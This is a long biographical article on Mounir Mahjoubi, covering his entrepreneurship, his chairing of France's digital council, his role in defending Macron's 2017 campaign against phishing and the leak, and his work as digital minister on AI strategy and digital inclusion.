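# Mounir Mahjoubi: digital entrepreneur, head of the Conseil national du numérique and Secretary of State

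## How did Mahjoubi go from network technician to head of the Conseil national du numérique?

Mounir Mahjoubi (born 1 March 1984) is a French entrepreneur and former politician who was Secretary of State for Digital Affairs from May 2017 to March 2019. He started out as a teenage technician at an internet provider, co-founded an online market for local food in 2010 and worked for two Socialist presidential candidates. From February 2016 to January 2017 he chaired the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French Digital Council. He left to run the digital side of Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and then joined Macron's first government. In 2019 he sought his party's nomination for mayor of Paris. He sat in parliament until June 2022, then went back to business.

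### The offices

CNNum is an independent advisory commission. A presidential decree of 29 April 2011 created it with 18 members, as a minister explained in reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 108726*. A second decree, in December 2012, widened its remit to all the effects of digital technology on society and the economy, and by the time Mahjoubi arrived it had 30 members. The government may consult the council on bills and draft regulations, and the council can also take up subjects on its own initiative. It publishes its opinions, but ministers can ignore them. One deputy thought they did this far too often, and in a written question that the Assemblée nationale published before Mahjoubi's term, he listed several neglected opinions and asked whether the government meant to keep the council at all.

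In France, a Secretary of State is a junior minister, not a senior one as in Washington or London. A deputy is an elected member of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament. Nobody may hold both positions for long, so each candidate for deputy runs with a substitute (*suppléant*), who takes over the seat a month after the deputy joins the government and gives it back a month after the deputy leaves the government. Mahjoubi won a Paris seat in June 2017, when he was already a minister, and his substitute, Delphine O, replaced him in July. He left the government on 27 March 2019 and became a deputy again on 28 April.

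### Technician, student, campaigner

At 16, Mahjoubi went to work for Club-Internet, a French internet provider, which trained him as a network technician. He was also a union representative for the CFDT, one of France's large union confederations.

His studies are harder to establish. The most certain degree is a master's in finance and strategy from Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, in 2009. The New European's *Mounir Mahjoubi*, a profile published in the weeks after he became a minister, calls it a master's in economics and lists another master's, from the Sorbonne, before it. The Sorbonne degree is probably his law course at the university of Paris 1, which carries the Sorbonne name. CCME, a Moroccan public body for Moroccans living abroad, says he went on from Sciences Po to "the American University of Cambridge". No well-known university has that name. CCME may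 be referring to a stay in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but it gives neither a date nor a degree, so his American studies are best treated as unconfirmed.

Mahjoubi joined the Socialist Party at 18. In 2006 he helped create Ségosphère, a movement supporting Ségolène Royal, the party's candidate in the 2007 presidential election. CCME says he ran Royal's whole digital campaign, but that is a much bigger job, and the smaller claim is safer. In 2012 he worked on the digital side of François Hollande's winning campaign.

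### La Ruche qui dit Oui

Between the two campaigns, Mahjoubi co-founded the business that made his name as an entrepreneur, La Ruche qui dit Oui ("the hive that says yes", known in Britain as The Food Assembly). Equanum, the company behind it, has been active since 1 October 2010, according to its Insee company record, *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025). Paterson, in *The Food Assembly*, names Guilhem Chéron, Marc-David Choukroun and Mahjoubi as the founders. They had noticed that farmers were short of money while shoppers wanted other ways to buy food, as the company's team recalled in The Food Assembly's *Reinventing Local Food Supply in Connected Cities* (2017).

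The business combines a website with a network of local collection points called "assemblies". Someone in the neighbourhood signs up to lead each one, finds a venue, recruits producers from within 150 miles and maintains the assembly's web page. Tech.eu's *An acquired taste* (2014) likened this set-up to a cross between a farmers' market and a buying group. Each week the farmers and food makers decide what to offer and set their own prices. They can also set a minimum order, so they know before setting out whether the trip is worthwhile. Shoppers have a limited time to order online, and they get their money back if a producer doesn't deliver because the minimum wasn't reached, as FAO's *The Food Assembly (La Ruche qui dit Oui)* explains.

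According to the magazine Shareable, the producer receives more than 80 percent of the price, and the local host and the company share the rest.

The first assembly opened near Toulouse in September 2011. Three years later there were more than 500 in France, with over 3,000 farmers delivering to them, and by 2017 the network had passed 900. The European Commission's *Digital Single Market in practice* presented the company as a model of the collaborative economy on 17 May 2017, the day Mahjoubi became a minister. He can claim a share in the idea and the launch, but he left in 2012 to work for Hollande, and nearly all of the growth came later, under the people who stayed.

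From 2013 to 2016 he was deputy general manager of BETC Digital, a marketing agency in the Havas group. In September 2016 he founded French Bureau, a consultancy meant to help large companies innovate. He had by then chaired CNNum for seven months. Holding both roles was not irregular, because council members were volunteers with jobs elsewhere and the council published their declarations of interests.

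### At the head of the council

President Hollande named Mahjoubi chair on 2 February 2016, to succeed Benoît Thieulin. Mahjoubi had worked on Hollande's campaign, but his experience in a start-up, an agency and a network room also made him a reasonable choice. CCME noted at the time that the post was unpaid. Bonnet (2016), the council's general secretary, wrote in *Transformation numérique* that the council had 15 men and 15 women, all volunteers on three-year terms, including researchers, investors, activists and managers from large firms. The operating budget for the year was 90,087 euros, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *Rapport d'activité 2016* (2017).

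The chairman of CNNum cannot speak for it alone. Mahjoubi picked four vice-presidents and met them weekly to set the agenda, but the full membership voted on opinions at monthly meetings, and a permanent staff of about a dozen helped to write them. He could still set a style of work, and in the press release announcing the vice-presidents (Conseil national du numérique, 2016), he said he wanted recommendations that the government, Parliament and above all ordinary users could put into practice directly.

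Small firms were the first test. On 23 March 2016 four ministers, Macron among them as minister of the economy, asked the council how to bring small and medium-sized businesses into the digital economy. The council met 200 companies and compared policy in 14 countries. Its diagnosis, in July, was that France had no policy on the scale of the problem and invested too little public money in it. More than a hundred officials, business groups and local bodies then helped to work out five proposals:

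- a network of "digital ambassadors" to advise firms
- an online platform of resources that each firm could tailor to its needs
- regional financial aid for small businesses
- shared access to specialist digital skills
- help with selling abroad online

Mahjoubi led the group on the resource platform, and other members led the remaining four. The council adopted the opinion unanimously on 7 October. In December Michel Sapin, who had by then taken over the economy ministry, promised a support plan based on it. The ministry would add new networks to its existing programme for small firms, and regions that volunteered would test "digital cheques", which would use European funds to help firms pay for their first project. This was a fairly good result for an advisory body, although Sapin was announcing plans a few months before an election.

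Mahjoubi had less to do with the work on universities. Thierry Mandon, the junior minister for higher education, had requested it in November 2015, before Mahjoubi arrived, and the vice-president Sophie Pène led it. The Conseil national du numérique's *Université numérique* (2016), published in May, offered universities a framework for planning their own digital changes, from teaching spaces and course material to data and business models. The government moved quickly in this case, and in September the ministry opened a call for experimental projects built around the framework. More than 200 people from the sector helped revise it in workshops that autumn. By the time of the annual report, the ministry and several institutions were using the new version.

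Artificial intelligence was only a minor topic in this period. At a Franco-German conference in Berlin in December 2016, CNNum and its German counterpart called for a research programme on AI that would cover its effects on society and jobs as well as its applications. Mahjoubi argued there that cooperation between the two countries had to include fair taxation, civil liberties and how automation was changing work, as well as support for start-ups.

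### Encryption and the TES file

On civil liberties, the council opposed the government that had appointed it. In the summer of 2016, the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, and his German counterpart, Thomas de Maizière, called for a European initiative to limit encryption, which they saw as an obstacle to fighting terrorism. Several council members replied in *Le Monde* on 22 August, with outside experts such as the head of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Their main argument was that a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets the police read encrypted messages, can also be used by anyone else who finds it, so everyone's security would suffer for the sake of a tiny number of suspects.

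The council then took up the subject officially, and in Berlin it asked for a European right to encryption. It did some groundwork for a formal opinion during Mahjoubi's term, but the opinion was still unfinished in April 2017, three months after he had left. The annual report records no answer from the government.

The dispute over identity cards went further. On 30 October 2016 the government published a decree extending the TES database (*titres électroniques sécurisés*, or secure electronic documents) from passports to national identity cards. The database already covered about 15 million people and would eventually cover nearly 60 million. It would hold each person's civil status, address, height, eye colour, photograph, signature and two fingerprints. The government said it wanted to fight document fraud and make identity documents simpler to issue.

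A week later, in *Fichier TES* (2016), a press release of 7 November, the Conseil national du numérique called for a halt. It warned that a later government could lift the decree's limits on the file's use by changing a few lines, after an opinion from the CNIL that the government could ignore. It also warned that a central file of this size would attract hackers, and cited a leak of data on 55 million voters in the Philippines that April. One alternative was to store each person's biometric data on a chip in the card, where only the holder would have it.

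After an online consultation and a round of expert hearings, the Conseil national du numérique (2016) delivered its full opinion on 9 December. It made three recommendations:

- The government should suspend the decree until it had published a justification for storing the data centrally and held a public debate on other designs.
- It should open a broader debate on identity, both on official papers and online.
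- It should change the way the state chooses technology, with an impact study before any major digital project.

The council argued that merging the two databases did little to achieve the aims, which it did not dispute. Officials already checked an applicant's proof of address and existing papers, and a fingerprint was only one more indicator. The government also expected to save the equivalent of 1,300 full-time posts, but most of that saving seemed to come from vehicle registration.

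The government never granted the suspension, but it made two concessions in November, before the full opinion was published. Applicants would be able to keep their fingerprints out of the central file, and two state bodies, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the digital directorate DINSIC, would audit the system's security. The council's protest surely helped, but Parliament was also debating the file, and nobody can say how much of the result was due to the council.

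The audit came out after Mahjoubi's departure and confirmed one of the council's fears. The Interior Ministry had insisted that TES could only *authenticate* people, by checking that applicants were who they claimed to be, and could not *identify* them by searching for the owner of a fingerprint. The point was sensitive because the Constitutional Council had struck down an earlier electronic identity card in 2012, partly for allowing such searches. The auditors judged the design principles of TES acceptable for data of this kind, but found security weaknesses and concluded that someone could technically use the system for identification. The ministry pressed on with plans to extend it to identity cards within weeks. The Conseil national du numérique's *Fichier TES* (2017), dated 8 February, accused the ministry of quoting only the convenient part of the audit and asked again for a suspension.

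Mahjoubi resigned on 17 January 2017, less than a year into a three-year term, to join Macron's campaign team. His work at the council had already brought him close to Macron's circle. He met Alexis Kohler, Macron's chief of staff at the ministry, in his first month as chair, and Macron attended the council's handover ceremony in March 2016. Three vice-presidents ran CNNum together after Mahjoubi left. In October 2017, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Marie Ekeland succède à Mounir Mahjoubi à la tête du Conseil national* (2017) announced the investor Marie Ekeland as the next chair. She and almost all the council's members resigned that December.

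## What did he do in Macron's 2017 campaign, and did its defence against hackers work?

Mahjoubi left CNNum to work for Macron, who had never held elected office and had no established party behind him. As digital director he ran a team of 18, many of whom spent their days making videos and other campaign material, according to The Independent's *Emmanuel Macron's team prepared decoy for Russian hackers*, a New York Times report from the days after the vote. He said his job was to make sure the campaign's message got through.

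Mahjoubi did not run all of the campaign's digital work. For example, its data-driven canvassing owed a good deal to an outside firm, LMP. Macron had approached the firm in 2016, before Mahjoubi joined, according to Prospect's *How big data helped secure Emmanuel Macron’s astounding victory*.

Mahjoubi's team took on security because somebody had to. A forum user, lab34, in *Hackers Came, but the French Were Prepared*, remembered hearing him say on the radio that neither he nor his staff were security specialists. That is thin evidence, but it fits his background as a former network technician and his staff's work, which was mostly making things for social media.

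Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, a study for the Atlantic Council and the French armed forces ministry's research institute, describes the help and warnings Macron's campaign received. ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, held a workshop for the parties in October 2016, which only the National Front skipped, and visited Macron's headquarters in early February 2017. The staff then switched from the messaging app Telegram, which the agency considered risky because of its Russian origins, to WhatsApp. They also sorted their conversations by risk, using email for logistics, encrypted apps for confidential matters, and face-to-face conversations for anything sensitive. It is unclear whether this last rule was Mahjoubi's idea, but it turned out to matter a lot.

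### The attack

The phishing, an attempt to trick people into typing their passwords into false login pages, started in December 2016. Official-looking emails sent readers to exact copies of the sign-in page for Microsoft's OneDrive, where the campaign kept its email and files. The false pages had addresses such as onedrive-en-marche.fr and mail-en-marche.fr, with hyphens where the usual address had dots. When someone logged in there, the attackers got the password and could read the mailbox, then use what they learned to write a more convincing email to the next person. Mahjoubi said in The Daily Beast's *Fighting Back Against Putin’s Hackers* (2017) that by late April he had counted about ten such addresses that he connected to one group.

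Some attackers also used "tabnabbing". The victim clicks a link, which opens a genuine website in a new tab. Meanwhile, a script replaces the webmail page in the old tab with a fake page with a notice that the session has expired, and the victim logs in again on returning to it. Other emails used colleagues' names. One came from "mounir.mahjobi", one letter short of the real address, and offered a document with advice on protecting against cyberattacks.

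On 24 April, the day after the first round of voting, a researcher at the Japanese security company Trend Micro attributed the attacks to a group the company called Pawn Storm, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. According to Fortune's *Macron Campaign Was Target of Cyber Attacks by Spy-Linked Group* (2017), a Reuters report, the false sites had the same digital fingerprints as the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee in the United States. Several security firms had tied the group to the Russian state, some of them to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ANSSI confirmed the attacks and agreed that the method was typical of Pawn Storm, but it would not name a culprit because another group could have copied the method. Russia denied any involvement.

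Mahjoubi told The Daily Beast the next day that he was sure nobody had broken through. On 26 April the campaign repeated that the attackers had failed to compromise any data, according to Fortune's *France’s Macron Campaign Emails Appear to Be Leaked Online* (2017). This was wrong. The newest stolen emails date from 24 April, so someone had very probably been inside a mailbox the day before he spoke. The blog post *Macron’s False Documents* (emptywheel, 2017) treats his denial as deliberate, and understandable, disinformation. He may instead not have known about the breach, but either way his other statements about the affair should be read with some care.

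At 7.59 pm on Friday 5 May, two days before the run-off against Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front, an anonymous user posted links to about nine gigabytes of files. Unpacked, they came to 15 gigabytes and included some 21,000 emails. They came from the work and private accounts of at least five people: a speechwriter, two members of parliament, the head of Macron's youth movement and the campaign treasurer, Cédric O. American far-right activists spread the links under the hashtag #MacronLeaks, WikiLeaks passed them on at 9.31 pm, and within a day the hashtag had appeared in almost half a million tweets. At 11.56 pm, four minutes before the legal ban on campaigning began, En Marche confirmed the hack and said that whoever was circulating the files had mixed forgeries in with the real ones.

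### False passwords and false accounts

Mahjoubi's team had been responding to phishing attempts for months. The simplest measure was a weekly message to all staff with screenshots of the false addresses found that week. It cost almost nothing and dealt with the weakness of people reading too fast.

As a second measure, Mahjoubi's team filled in the attackers' phishing forms with large numbers of logins. Such forms normally collect a short list of passwords, nearly all of them real. The team mostly wanted to waste the attackers' time, since they then had to try each login to find out which worked.

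The team also created fake email accounts and filled them with invented documents. An attacker who got into one would have to read its contents to judge whether it was genuine. Mahjoubi called this "blurring", and banks already used versions of it. Morgan Marquis-Boire, a former Google security engineer, explained in The Outline's *Emmanuel Macron’s tech chief claims he outwitted hackers* that a defender could combine the two tricks by answering a phishing email with the login to a dummy account and letting the intruder log in. He thought this was feasible and rather clever.

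Some of these inventions seem to have ended up in the leak. One email discusses a plan to scrap the Airbus A400M, a European military aircraft, and buy from Boeing after the election. Its recipients include "David Teubey", a character from an old French comedy act whose surname is back-slang for "stupid". It is copied to "bill.trumendous@cia.gov", named after a CIA agent in a French spy spoof. Jeangène Vilmer concludes that the campaign wrote the email, and a Russian or American forger seems unlikely to have included jokes that only French readers would get.

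One of Macron's colleagues later admitted that the absurd fakes also let the team pass off a genuine email as a forgery, which was effective but hardly honest. In the email, a manager wrote of laying off as many staff as possible after 5 May.

### Did he save the campaign?

Much of the press thought the campaign's defence against hackers had worked. The World Economic Forum ran an article titled *How Macron's team thwarted the hackers with one simple trick*, and SC Media's *Macron’s digital director reveals campaign of guerilla cyber-defence* reported that the campaign had "headed off" the attacks. Both relied on interviews Mahjoubi had given to other outlets.

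Mahjoubi himself claimed much less. "I don't think we prevented them," he told the New York Times. "We just slowed them down." He said he would be happy if the attackers had lost a single minute.

The campaign's defence failed to keep hackers out. They took five people's mail, and a journalist who spent a year on the files estimated that about 80 percent of the leak was genuine.

The second half is harder to check, because nearly everything known about the scale of the deception comes from Mahjoubi and his colleagues. Jeangène Vilmer's study, the most detailed account, also relies on their interviews for this. Mahjoubi refused to describe the false documents. The emptywheel post questioned how 18 busy people could have produced so many of them and suggested, without direct evidence, that French intelligence might have helped. Calcalist's column *How Macron's Team May Have Changed Cybersecurity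 Forever* took no position on whether Mahjoubi had fed the hackers any false data. The joke emails make it likely that he did, but they don't show how much time the attackers lost, and the attackers have never given their account.

There is one indirect argument that the decoys delayed the leak. The Daily Beast's *Did Macron Outsmart Campaign Hackers?*, published the day after the leak, suggested that the leakers may not have known which files were real, which would partly explain why they published so late. That is possible, but releasing the files just before the ban on campaigning also had an obvious advantage, since Macron could not answer in any detail. And if the attackers were still copying emails on 24 April, they had only eleven days to go through the newest ones, whether or not these included decoys.

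The better case for the tactic rests on its effect after the release. In CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*, Boris Toucas argues that the campaign won by casting doubt on the whole collection within hours. It announced that the collection contained fakes, Mahjoubi said that some were the campaign's own, and nobody could sort true from false before Sunday's vote. Reporters shifted their attention from the documents to the attack. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because the hackers' own forgeries, such as one showing a drug purchase with a Bitcoin payment that never took place, also cast doubt on the collection.

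The tactic also had drawbacks. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs a security company, warned in SC Media that decoys take a lot of time and can do more harm than good in an organisation that has not mastered the basics. The blog emptywheel pointed out that when a campaign admits to forging documents, it becomes harder to prove who attacked it, because any clue in the files might be a plant.

Then there are the reasons for the leak's small effect that had little or nothing to do with Mahjoubi's decoys.

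The leak's timing hurt the attackers as well as Macron. French law bans campaigning from midnight on Friday until the last polls close at 8 pm on Sunday. This kept Macron quiet, but also left his opponents almost no time to find a story in the nine gigabytes of leaked files and spread it. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought the leak came too late to matter.

Macron's team alerted the electoral commission on the Friday night. On Saturday the commission told the media not to pass on the material, a warning that JURIST's *France Election Commission warns media against reporting on hacked data* (2017) reported the same weekend. The commission added that republishing the files could be a crime. Most French outlets held back, and *Le Monde* promised to publish any revelations only after investigating them. The Outline credits this media blackout, not the technical team, with protecting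 Macron's reputation, though the campaign deserves a little of the credit for raising the alarm quickly.

The contents were also dull. One email was about a staff member's broken-down car, and another reprimanded someone for failing to invoice a cup of coffee. The habit of keeping sensitive matters out of email probably helped more here than any fake account.

Finally, the leak reached few of the people it was meant for. The data scientist Emilio Ferrara analysed 17 million tweets from the end of the campaign and found that the users who engaged with #MacronLeaks were mostly foreigners already interested in far-right politics, many of them American. Macron was also 20 to 25 points ahead in the polls, and he won with 66.1 percent of the vote. *#MacronLeaks* (2021), a case study in the Media Manipulation Casebook, calls the leak's overall impact debatable. Jeangène Vilmer admires the campaign's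 defence but thinks Macron would probably have won with a weaker one, though by a smaller margin.

Mahjoubi's team prepared its colleagues well and very likely helped to discredit the files, but it did not stop the theft. Macron was not about to lose either, so it is too strong to say that the team saved his campaign.

### Who did it?

The files contained clues pointing to Russia. Some of the treasurer's spreadsheets had Cyrillic metadata, the hidden record of who edited a file. It included the name of a man whom the Russian news site The Insider later found on a conference list under the number of a GRU unit. Someone else could have planted this evidence, and in June 2017 ANSSI's director, Guillaume Poupard, said the attack was so simple that practically anyone could have carried it out. Two years later Jeangène Vilmer judged that Russian intelligence had probably been involved and that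 the American far right had helped, mainly by spreading the leak. France had still not officially accused anyone.

On 29 April 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* held the GRU responsible for a series of attacks through APT28, including attempts to destabilise the 2017 elections. It was the first time France had made such a statement about the group, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*. An Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah (2025) named Macron's campaign among the targets. The ministry's statement gives the official French view of who attacked the election, but it offers no evidence about 2017 and does not mention the leak, so it is less certain who put the files online on 5 May.

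### A seat in parliament

On 6 April, during the presidential race, En Marche selected Mahjoubi as its own candidate for the National Assembly in the 16th constituency of Paris. His best-known opponent was Jean-Christophe Cambadélis, who led Mahjoubi's old party, the Socialists, and had represented the district for 20 years. By the time people voted, on 11 and 18 June, Mahjoubi was already a minister, and Macron's movement, now La République En Marche (LREM), was heading for a clear majority in the Assembly. Cambadélis was eliminated in the first round, but Mahjoubi won the second only narrowly, with 51 percent of the vote, according to the Interior Ministry's results.

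## What did he do as Secretary of State for Digital Affairs?

Mahjoubi held the post from 17 May 2017 to 27 March 2019. At first he reported directly to the prime minister, Édouard Philippe. Syntec Numérique (2017), the trade body for French software and IT companies, had asked for this arrangement during the campaign and welcomed it the day he took the post. Digital policy affects schools, courts, hospitals and taxes, and a junior minister in the economy ministry has little authority over these areas.

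Unlike earlier junior ministers, whose titles referred to the "digital economy", Mahjoubi was responsible for digital affairs as a whole, as he told deputies on 27 September 2017 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d'État chargé du numérique*, 2017). He saw his job as speeding up the other ministries, and said he would be proud to be the last person to hold it, because by then every minister would be doing the work. His four priorities were the economy, the state's own services, people left behind by technology, and security.

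Mahjoubi had modest means, with a personal staff of five. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, led on taxing the big internet platforms, two other ministers dealt with the digital divide between regions, and an independent regulator supervised the telecoms operators. Mahjoubi's most useful instrument was DINSIC, the state's digital directorate, whose engineers built and coordinated government systems. According to the directorate for public transformation (DITP, 2017), a decree of 20 November 2017 placed DINSIC under the digital minister by delegation from the prime minister, though the minister for state reform could also call on it.

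In the October 2018 reshuffle, he moved to the finance ministry, under Le Maire. He kept his portfolio but no longer reported directly to the prime minister.

### The 2018 AI strategy

President Hollande's government had presented a plan for artificial intelligence on 21 March 2017, before Mahjoubi took office, according to the Observatoire de l'IA de Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Timeline des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022). Philippe then asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and LREM deputy, to prepare a new strategy. Villani wrote in the foreword to his report that he had Mahjoubi's full support in setting its initial direction. CNNum lent its permanent staff to the work, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2018*.

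Villani's team held more than 300 hearings. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) records that on 29 March 2018 Villani and Mahjoubi opened the conference at the Collège de France at which Macron announced the AI strategy. The state would spend 1.5 billion euros on AI by the end of Macron's five-year term, including nearly 400 million for calls for projects and contests for radical innovations.

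Eight months later Mahjoubi and the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, signed a press kit that spelled out the measures, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). The main ones were:

- a network of AI institutes, known as 3IA, within a national programme run by Inria, the state's computer science research institute
- 190 research chairs, against about 20 at the time, and 500 funded doctoral students a year instead of 250
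- a supercomputer for AI research, near Paris
- permission for public researchers to spend half their time on a private project, up from a fifth
- more open public data, and a single point of access to health data, the Health Data Hub
- two "grand challenges", with about 30 million euros each over three years, on making AI systems reliable and on medical diagnosis
- an international panel of experts on AI, to be set up with Canada

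The research part was to cost just over a billion euros. The state would pay 665 million, and companies, universities and the European Union would pay the rest.

The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, later tried to work out what the state had actually spent. Its report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives these figures for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022. They are approximate because the ministries had not kept proper accounts of the programme and had great difficulty reconstructing them.

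| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Researchers benefited from this. The four institutes brought together 150 chairs, and universities and other bodies set up another 43 outside them, so the government kept its promise of 190. The supercomputer, Jean Zay, began operating in 2019 at 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second. This was more than the government had promised, but less than a tenth of the power of Summit, a US supercomputer of the time.

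Public services also got more than planned, but defence, the economy and higher education got less. Macron had wanted to double the number of students trained in AI, yet the money for degrees below the doctorate was never spent. The Cour des comptes found that there had been hardly any training or help for the industries most exposed to AI, and that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unimplemented in 2025. Mahjoubi left a year into this phase, so he bears little of the blame for how it ended.

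### Which parts did Mahjoubi handle?

Three groups of ministries were responsible for the AI strategy, covering research, the economy and public services, according to Etalab's *2ème Comité interministériel de la transformation publique* (2018). Vidal was responsible for research, even when she and Mahjoubi both signed the documents. Mahjoubi was more involved in coordination, data and the use of AI inside government. The strategy's first national coordinator worked within DINSIC from February 2018 to November 2019, but the position had little authority because more than twenty bodies helped run the strategy.

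On 18 September 2018 Mahjoubi appealed to companies to pool their data. The reason, given in the Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2018), was that a data set's value grows faster than its size. For example, one farm's records are worth almost nothing, but an AI system can learn from the records of thousands of farms. The government asked for examples of data-sharing schemes so that it could decide how to support them, and received more than 70 replies in two months. It planned to open a call for funded projects at the end of March 2019, when Mahjoubi was leaving office.

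In June 2018, DINSIC and the DITP invited government departments to propose experiments with AI in public services. They received 52 proposals and chose six, which Mahjoubi was to introduce at an event on 21 November, according to the programme from the Ministère de l'Économie. One project was meant to improve care after operations by helping with diagnosis, and another to help environmental inspectors choose which sites to check. Each team got ten months of technical and strategic support from the state, including from a new "Lab IA" within DINSIC, and was supposed to finish with a working prototype that its users had tested.

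This was a sensible way to start, because a department could find out whether a tool was useful without spending much. But six prototypes were far from enough to change how the state works. In 2025 the Cour des comptes judged that French public administration was behind on AI overall, despite scattered initiatives. It partly attributed this to the years after 2022, when AI in government was no longer a priority.

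### What he said about AI

At the September 2017 hearing, Mahjoubi suggested that the state might use AI in schools, the courts and everyday policing. He said the opportunities should not hide the risks, or the risks hide the opportunities.

He then raised three questions for Villani to take up: whether AI should be allowed to make administrative decisions, whether autonomous machines should act on a battlefield without human control, and whether AI should analyse people's health data to predict their risk of illness. He did not answer them, but argued that France had to settle such questions itself and steer research and investment accordingly, or live with choices made elsewhere.

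The foreword that he and Vidal signed in November 2018 was more upbeat. They called AI an immense opportunity and an immense responsibility, and argued that France's values would help make the country a leader. Such language is usual for a government launch and involves little commitment. The questions of 2017 better show what he thought the hard problems were.

In autumn 2017, his comments on employment were mostly about a shortage of workers. He and Muriel Pénicaud, the labour minister, had asked companies how many people they would hire for certain digital jobs, so that the state could open training places to match. A former network technician, he argued that France had recruited too many engineers and programmers and neglected technicians, who could train in six months to two years. He told deputies that more than 90 percent of people on the new short courses found work. These comments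 concerned digital jobs in general, and he and Pénicaud left the effects of AI to a separate study.

### The France Stratégie study

The two ministers commissioned it from France Stratégie, a research and planning body attached to the prime minister. The work ran from 9 October 2017 to 29 March 2018, the day of Macron's announcement, according to France Stratégie's *Artificial Intelligence and Work* (2018). The economists Salima Benhamou and Lionel Janin heard from almost 60 people and met unions and employers. They wanted to know whether AI would change work abruptly or continue the changes computers had been making for decades.

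Benhamou and Janin (2018), in *Intelligence artificielle et travail*, began with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation could threaten up to 47 percent of jobs. Benhamou and Janin thought this was too high because it treated each occupation as a single unit. Most jobs involve many tasks, and automating some of them doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. Researchers who had counted task by task estimated that between 10 and 15 percent of jobs were at risk. Benhamou and Janin looked closely at three sectors rather than producing a national figure of their own.

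**Transport.** About 800,000 people in France worked as drivers, and self-driving vehicles could change their work radically, though nobody could say when. The paper described a scenario in which lorries travelled in convoys on the motorway, with a driver only in the first. Haulage firms would then need fewer long-distance drivers, but more local ones to bring lorries to the motorway, and some new staff to supervise fleets remotely. Cheaper haulage might also increase demand.

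In banking, customer advisers made up just under a fifth of the roughly 200,000 employees. The authors expected chatbots to answer the simple questions, so banks would need fewer advisers, and those who stayed would handle harder cases all day. They thought this would speed up an existing decline without a sharp break.

In health, they expected tasks to move between professions more than jobs to disappear. If software can read routine scans, radiologists can concentrate on difficult cases, and a trained radiographer might make the first diagnosis. Nurses could likewise take on some of doctors' work.

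They observed that dull tasks also give workers a rest, so someone left with only complicated cases after a machine takes over the dull ones may be overloaded. Employers could also use AI to monitor workers more closely and reduce them to carrying out its instructions. Whether this happened would depend on how employers organised the work and who benefited from higher productivity.

Benhamou and Janin made three recommendations:

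- Each industry should study which of its tasks AI could take over, so that employers and workers had time to prepare.
- The state should train specialists to build AI, and teach other workers about the technical, legal, economic and ethical issues in using it.
- It should give better protection to people in the few sectors where automation threatened many jobs, with training in separate blocks of skills that they could take to another occupation.

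The study's weakest argument is that earlier technologies did not destroy jobs on a massive scale overall. Its example is German carmakers, which employed 100,000 more people in 2016 than twenty years before, despite their robots. The study also acknowledges the problem with this comparison, which is that AI takes over mental tasks and software can spread much faster than machinery. France Stratégie's *Bane or Boon* (2018), an article for general readers, makes a stronger claim, that new jobs are almost certain to appear.

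More recent estimates put more French jobs at risk, and sooner. In a study cited in SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026), the credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened jobs estimated that nearly five million jobs, about one in six, were at risk by the end of the decade. That is also a forecast, but it makes the slow progress on training that the Cour des comptes criticised in 2025 look more serious.

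### People who cannot use digital services

Mahjoubi seems to have cared most about digital inclusion. He told deputies that he had spent his youth in public internet rooms because he could not afford a connection at home. In a foreword to Arcep's *Le baromètre du numérique* (2017), a yearly survey of how the French use technology, he committed to making digital technology an opportunity for everyone.

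By his figures, 13 million people, a fifth of the population, did not use the internet or struggled with it. He thought three quarters of them could learn to manage alone after a few dozen hours of help, but the remaining quarter, about 5 percent of the population, would always need help from a person at a counter.

Agencies already helped people, but each only with its own forms. A kind and competent adviser at the family benefits office might be unable to help with a letter from the job centre, so the person would have to start again somewhere else. Mahjoubi wanted every area to have a shared system for finding people in difficulty, sending them to an association or public office, and paying for the help. His two models were Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor department north-east of Paris where the agencies pooled information and money, and the Aquitaine region, which gave people a voucher to spend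 at any of a network of associations.

At a second hearing on 25 October 2017, published by the Assemblée nationale, he told deputies that he hoped to have a national strategy by December. The strategy came in September 2018, nine months late, and included a training voucher, the *pass numérique*, much like Aquitaine's. He left the government six months later, so others had to make it reach millions of people.

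### Putting public services online

The government aimed to put every administrative procedure for citizens and businesses online by 2022. This was difficult because each ministry had built its own systems, and many of them could not exchange data. According to Mahjoubi, the state was spending nearly 6 billion euros a year on its digital infrastructure, yet a citizen might need about twenty logins. He said that 40 to 50 percent of people gave up on online services because they didn't know how to identify themselves.

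His answer was a common platform, which he asked DINSIC to design. It had three parts:

- a single digital identity for each person
- a common format in which government departments could exchange data, so that people did not have to supply the same address or income several times
- built-in protection, with a record of each exchange that the citizen could consult

He was right that the rules had to change along with the software. Benefits offices, job centres and the tax authority all asked about income, but some wanted it before deductions and others after, for last month or for two years ago. He said that putting these forms online unchanged would only digitise the complexity.

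Two departments were testing online applications for the disabled adults' allowance, which had already cut processing times by two to three weeks. A small team in DINSIC had built a system that let a firm bid for a public contract with little more than its company number, and Brittany was the first region to try it.

Deputies were less sure about the plan. Marie-George Buffet, a Communist, pointed out that foreigners applying for residence permits now booked appointments online and were then told to come back in six months, and that a website did not help if there were too few officials behind it. Laure de La Raudière said she wanted to believe Mahjoubi but thought the obstacles in the administration's culture and organisation were much bigger than he suggested.

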